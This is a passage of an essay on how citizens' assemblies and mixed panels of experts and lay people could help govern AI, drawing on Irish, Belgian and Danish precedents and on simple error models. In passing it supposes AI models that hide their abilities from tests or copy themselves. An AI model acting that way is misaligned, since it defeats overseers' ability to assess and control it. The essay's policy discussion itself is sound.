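The same survey found that members had on average become more favourable to AI, a statistically significant shift. The final report doesn't give the size of the shift, and it could have been small. If five of the 39 members who answered had moved up one point and nobody had moved down, a paired t-test, the usual check on a before-and-after change, would still have given a significant result. The report also mentions no control group, so something other than the assembly could explain part of the change.

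A Norwegian experiment makes it more likely that the assembly itself had an effect. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a Deliberative Poll, with a control group, on using AI to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses.

Learning about AI doesn't always reassure people, however. The audience at the Harvard event raised its estimates of existential risk after a talk on the subject. What people learn seems to matter as well as how much.

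The Swiss proposal on research funding names EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss open model, among its examples. Members may have chosen these examples because they followed the briefer, or because they already trusted universities, as 57% of the survey's respondents did before the assembly met, and lived near EPFL.

The shift doesn't show that members became less accurate, since they may have dropped unfounded fears. It also doesn't show that they became more alike, because the spread of their views can widen or narrow when the average changes. Even if the spread stayed the same, their reasons could have become less varied. Asking members to list possible harms from AI, the exercise suggested earlier for chatbot users, on the first morning and again on the last afternoon would show whether this happened.

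### Briefing a panel without making it uniform

Recording members' judgments before they first talk takes little effort and preserves evidence that a panel can't recover later. Everyone in the Navajas experiment wrote an answer first, so the experiment doesn't show how much this step helped. But Almaatouq and colleagues' check for skewed estimates needs only the initial answers, not the correct one, so organisers could use it on questions about AI. The records would also show who resisted the group's influence. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using this resistance to improve a group's estimate, since influence can lead a biased crowd to agree on a value far from the truth. Some people resist because they know something and others because they are stubborn, so organisers should ask for their reasons before giving them extra weight.

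The evidence on opposed experts is more direct. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges chose between two competing statements, and debate helped them correct their judgments.

Karge's model suggests why this could protect a panel. If 15% of the briefed members still follow an expert but split evenly between the two sides, their votes cancel. In the earlier example of 151 members, the majority is then right more than 99% of the time, compared with 90% when one mistaken expert briefs the panel. The protection shrinks if the mistaken expert is the better speaker, and disappears if both experts make the same mistake. For example, two specialists may disagree about extinction but both wrongly assume that staff will respond to an alarm.

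Organisers could instead brief different tables differently. If three briefers are each wrong one time in five, independently of one another, all three are wrong less than 1% of the time and exactly two are wrong about 10% of the time. When two are wrong, the third briefer's followers offset half of the effect. It is doubtful that the briefers' errors would be independent, though, given how similarly experts underestimated AI progress. The Navajas experiment supports keeping tables separate until each has reached its own answer, but its tables had no briefings, so it doesn't test whether varying them helps. Tables that learned different facts might also find it harder to agree on which safeguard was better.

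Letting members call their own witnesses is the step with the least evidence. In the polls that Goyal and colleagues studied, small groups drafted and ranked questions for an expert panel, which gave them some control over what they learned, but they did not choose who answered. Nobody varied this step, so its effect is unknown. Newcomers will often ask for someone the first speaker mentioned, and a vote on witnesses favours the concerns most members already share. It might be better to let each table call one witness without the others' approval. One table could then hear from a nurse or a control-room operator about ignored alarms, even if the rest of the panel wanted another AI researcher.

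## Panels that seat experts and lay people together

Specialists and lay people tend to make different mistakes. Lay people underestimate how fast AI will advance and can rarely check a technical method, while specialists have seldom operated the safeguards they design. A body that includes both might therefore meet more of the conditions than either group alone. Organisers can seat everyone on one panel, have separate groups pass a draft back and forth, or let a lay panel set the questions and review the experts' answers.

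Suppose a government will require AI companies to report serious safety failures to an inspectorate, and must decide which failures count as serious and how companies should report them.

### One panel with both kinds of member

On a mixed panel, a nurse might suggest that employees report failures anonymously, as staff do on her ward. A researcher might reply that the test logs would identify the engineer anyway. The nurse might then propose that the inspectorate receive all the logs automatically, so that nobody has to inform on a colleague. Neither would have found this solution alone. Hong and Page's relay search needs this kind of exchange, in which each person builds on what the other has said.

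How often this happens depends on whether people meddle with points they don't understand. Suppose the plan has a technical point and a staffing point, and each can be sound or flawed. On a turn, a specialist fixes a flawed technical point 40% of the time and spoils a sound one 2% of the time, while a citizen does each 10% of the time. On the staffing point, a citizen fixes a flaw 20% of the time and spoils a sound version 5% of the time, while a specialist does each 5% of the time. If members speak in random order for many turns, the panel ends up like this:

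| Group of eight | Technical point sound | Staffing point sound | Both sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight citizens | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Eight specialists | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| Six citizens, two specialists | 69% | 76% | 52% |
| The same mix, each leaving the other's point alone | 95% | 80% | 76% |

These rates are invented, but they suggest that seating experts and lay people together achieves little by itself. Most of the gain comes from members knowing when to abstain. This is difficult because people judge their own knowledge badly and the panel has to agree on which group should judge each point. For example, an engineer who built an alarm may think that whether anyone answers it is a technical question, and so one for engineers.

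When citizens leave technical points to two specialists, they are following opinion leaders in Karge's sense, so no one corrects a mistake both specialists make.

Seating experts and lay people together makes a panel more capable and widens its range of heuristics, but it doesn't make the members score options the same way. A specialist can settle a factual dispute, such as whether logs identify the engineer. But if she fears that minor reports will swamp the inspectors and another member wants every failure reported, her expertise can't settle how serious a failure must be before the company reports it.

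### What happened when politicians joined citizens

The best-documented mixed panels combine citizens with politicians, who are experts in parliamentary procedure but not usually in the subject. Ireland's Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 had 66 randomly selected citizens and 33 politicians. Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum*, found no evidence that the politicians dominated the discussions. The politicians leaned slightly liberal, but this had little effect on the outcomes.

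The Brussels regional parliament and the city's French-speaking parliament have permanently adopted committees that seat 45 citizens with 15 members of parliament. The members of parliament come from the parliamentary committee responsible for the issue. Over four days, the committees hear experts, deliberate and write recommendations for the ministers in charge, according to Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Fusing representative and deliberative democracy*. The first five topics included homelessness, biodiversity and the introduction of 5G. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Deliberative Committees* reports that 95% of the members of parliament said citizens had contributed to constructive discussions, and 82% of the citizens felt they understood the political system better. Democracy Technologies describes a similar committee in Wallonia, where 10 members of parliament and 30 citizens spent five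 days on the crisis of democracy.

These ratings show that the two groups got on well, but not that a mixed committee wrote better recommendations than an ordinary one would have. The Irish finding on dominance also may not carry over to AI. A citizen can answer a politician on marriage from her own experience and values, but these give her no basis for disputing a researcher's claim that a test can detect a model hiding its abilities.

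An AI panel could copy a precaution used in Brussels. A small governance committee, including the chair, the facilitator and two randomly chosen citizens, meets after every session, according to OECD OPSI, a public-sector innovation observatory. If a specialist had dominated a table's discussion, the citizens could say so before the next session.

ConstitutionNet's *Belgium's experiment in permanent forms of deliberative democracy* calls the mix of citizens and politicians key to Ireland's success, because both groups had to endorse the result before anyone would carry it out. But the recommendations of Ireland's next assembly, which had 99 citizens and no politicians, also led to a constitutional change. In *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums*, Courant links the mixed convention to the 2015 vote for same-sex marriage and the citizens-only assembly to the 2018 vote to legalise abortion.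 So including politicians may help a panel's proposals become law, but it wasn't necessary in Ireland.

These bodies don't allocate seats in the proportions that did best in the simulations, where the best groups on smoother problems had between a third and nine-tenths top scorers. Brussels gives citizens three-quarters of the seats and politicians a quarter. The G1000 citizens' panels also give citizens three-quarters, but divide the rest equally among civil servants, politicians and employers. Landemore and Sakai suggest that citizens need a critical mass to feel confident enough to treat the experts as equals. The simulations leave out this effect because their solvers can't be intimidated. A panel with eight AI researchers and one citizen would probably lose the citizen's contribution altogether.

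### Passing a draft between separate groups

Organisers could keep the groups apart so that the specialists don't intimidate the citizens. Specialists would draft the reporting rule, and citizens would mark where they expect it to fail in a real workplace. The specialists would then revise it and send it back for further rounds. This would also let the citizens finish thinking before they read the specialists' reasons.

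This arrangement protects the differences between the groups, and simulations offer it some support. Hankins and colleagues tested a hybrid in which solvers took turns within subgroups, which then compared results. Landemore and Sakai report that diverse groups did best when skill didn't carry over from one problem to the next, led slightly when it carried over moderately, and tied with the top scorers when it carried over well. But those subgroups all scored answers the same way. Real groups may score them differently, and can then undo each other's changes indefinitely. For example, specialists might raise the threshold for a serious failure and citizens might lower it again, each group believing it is correcting the other's mistake.

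Rules can limit the damage, for example by requiring each group to give a reason for every change it makes and by letting everyone compare the final draft with all the earlier ones. Someone must also make the final decision, so power is shared less equally than it seems.

Most governments hold at most one round. In a report on deliberative bodies, the Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies (2026) recommends that institutions give reasons for their responses and that follow-up committees include citizens. If a ministry must explain why it rejected an idea, citizens can at least correct mistakes in its reasoning. Further rounds take time, and Landemore wants to begin with a worldwide online consultation because there may be too little time for one held in person.

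### When two groups' errors offset each other

Separate groups can also estimate the same figure, such as the share of failures that companies would conceal. Let the lay group's typical error be r times the specialists', and let ρ be the correlation between the two groups' errors. The simple average of their estimates beats the specialists' own estimate when

r² + 2ρr < 3

If the two groups' errors are unrelated, the lay group can be up to 1.7 times as far off as the experts and still help. The limit falls to 1.3 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and to 1.1 if it is 0.8.

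Experiments have found gains from combining different kinds of judgment, both in crowds that mixed intuitive with analytical judgments and in the fishery maps that combined several roles. But averaging all the maps at once let the anglers outweigh the other groups because there were more of them. A panel of 45 citizens and 15 specialists would therefore do better to take each group's estimate separately and then combine the two.

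Forecasts are a harder case. On ForecastBench, the public's median forecast had a squared error of 0.121, compared with 0.096 for the superforecasters. If the superforecasters already knew everything the public knew, and the public's forecasts were the same ones with noise added, averaging the two would raise the error to about 0.102. For averaging to help, the public has to know something the superforecasters missed, and the two scores aren't enough to tell whether it does.

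### A lay panel that sets the questions and reviews the answers

The Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament, made this design well known with the consensus conferences it ran from the late 1980s. Around 15 lay people spend two weekends learning about a technology and deciding what to ask a panel of experts. They help choose the experts, question them in public over several days, and then write a report among themselves. The experts can correct factual mistakes in it but can't change the conclusions.

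For the reporting rule, the panel might first decide that inspectors must hear of a failure within three days and that nobody should lose a job for reporting one. Specialists would then look for the design that best meets those aims. This goes further towards shared scoring than the other two arrangements, because the members first settle their disagreements about aims, by vote if necessary, and the specialists all work towards the chosen aims. The panel is also unlikely to introduce technical mistakes, since it doesn't write the technical parts. The last step would catch mistakes like the Swiss assembly's proposal to use digital signatures to prove that a person had made a work.

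Recognizing a correct answer is still a problem. If the specialists say that monitoring software will catch every failure, the panel can't tell whether that is true. The panel also loses much of its chance to improve an answer, because a nurse who knows that alarms get ignored can contribute only if her question gets asked.

An American assembly on AI planned by the political scientist Baobao Zhang has some of the same features. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Zhang explains that expert witnesses will write short memos, give presentations and answer questions, but won't be members. Members won't have to pass a test before voting, but surveys before and after will measure how much they learned. The surveys can't measure how well members judge a witness's answer, the skill this design relies on most.

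Another option, raised in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), is to fund an expert group to put AI questions to existing assemblies. The group could, for example, ask a standing climate assembly about AI's effect on the environment. This would save the cost of recruiting a new panel, but it would return the choice of question to the experts, who may never ask whether a model should be trained at all.

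### Current proposals for AI

The Edinburgh assembly of March 2026 was a stakeholder event, closer to a mixed panel than to a mini-public. Its 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public to contribute their expertise and experience. According to Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Governing the Future* (2026), after expert talks, 13 tables each worked from a different prompt, first in pairs and then together, and wrote three policy actions on cards. Facilitators grouped the cards on a wall and marked duplicates to show where agreement was strongest.

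One result fits the case for mixing experts and lay people. Participants who know hospitals noticed that although data protection law requires human involvement in significant automated decisions, nobody is clear what this means in a clinic where human and algorithmic judgment are intertwined, which leaves a gap in the safeguard. But marking duplicates favours ideas that many people already have, even though an idea that only one table had is the most useful to a search.

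Several tables independently called for a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. The published recommendation adds that the University of Edinburgh should be the assembly's institutional partner. The university commissioned the report, at least ten of the 13 speakers worked there, and another recommendation asks for long-term funding for the supercomputer it hosts. The university says that the recommendations are its own, shaped by the discussions. The organiser of a lay panel can have interests too, though that doesn't make a standing assembly a bad idea.

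In October 2026, Audrey Tang discussed such assemblies with Kevin Frazier of Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Introducing the interview, *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) argues that polls give only broad indications of how the public would judge particular proposals. Tang's model is the Taiwanese assembly of 2024, where AI only facilitated and an idea had to win over the nine other people at its table. That rule could reject many good ideas. If each of the nine independently had a 90% chance of accepting a good idea, it would get through only 39% of the time, and at 70% it would almost always fail. But people at a table influence one another, so a specialist could get an idea accepted by vouching for it or rejected by dismissing it.

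The August 2026 post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that citizens should not be asked to work out why a system failed, because diagnosis needs speed and specialised knowledge, and because sharing the details with a large group could itself be dangerous. Its author, Xiyue, thinks assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions respected those limits.

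This division is sensible, but it doesn't separate values from facts as cleanly as it seems to. To judge whether a company acted properly, citizens need to know which warnings it could have understood at the time, and that depends on the specialists' diagnosis. Setting acceptable risk as a number is also difficult, because the wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. An assembly would do better to state its limit as a rule, for example that a company must stop if inspectors can't rule out that a model could copy itself. Some diagnoses also aren't urgent, and in a later inquiry into why staff ignored an alarm, a nurse might be as useful as an engineer.

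Landemore and Sakai instead divide the work by policy area. They rank areas with an index based on how often American newspapers mention uncertainty about them, and suggest citizens for health care, a mixture for regulation and experts for national security. The pace of AI development belongs to both regulation and national security, so the scheme gives two answers. The index also doesn't measure smoothness as the simulations defined it, which concerned whether skill on one problem carries over to the next. Landemore and Sakai call the link between the index and smoothness a crude assumption.

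### Reasons for inclusion that don't depend on accuracy

Consent is one reason people can have a claim to take part even if they don't improve the answer. A company that trains a dangerous model imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, which is a strong argument for giving the public power to refuse. It is a weaker argument for a panel, because 40 people drawn by lot can't consent on behalf of millions who were never asked, let alone people in other countries. A referendum comes closer, though a minority still bears a risk it voted against. Consent also has to be informed, which makes accurate briefing more important.

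Fairness is a reason to give people equal chances of selection and the practical help they need to take part. The Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies, for example, lists reimbursed expenses, accessibility and several working languages. If one group gets most of the benefits of faster AI and another bears most of the danger, both should help decide the trade-off. But fairness doesn't entitle anyone to decide whether a detection method works.

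Many people may want to be heard. The University of Edinburgh cites a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. That is a good reason to open up those decisions, but an assembly may not satisfy the many people who weren't picked for it.

A more specific reason to include lay people is distrust of experts who have a stake in AI. Researchers at AI companies gain from releasing models, and many of the people most worried about catastrophe share funders and social circles. Citizens drawn by lot mostly have no such stake, so Landemore and Tang want an assembly to serve as a witness that rival companies and governments can believe. This justifies letting outsiders choose who testifies, see the evidence and publish what they find. It doesn't show that outsiders judge the evidence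 better, and a government could address much of the same worry by appointing retired inspectors or academics with no money in AI. Lay members are harder to replace where the public distrusts experts in general, but even then, whoever briefs them can reintroduce the conflict of interest.
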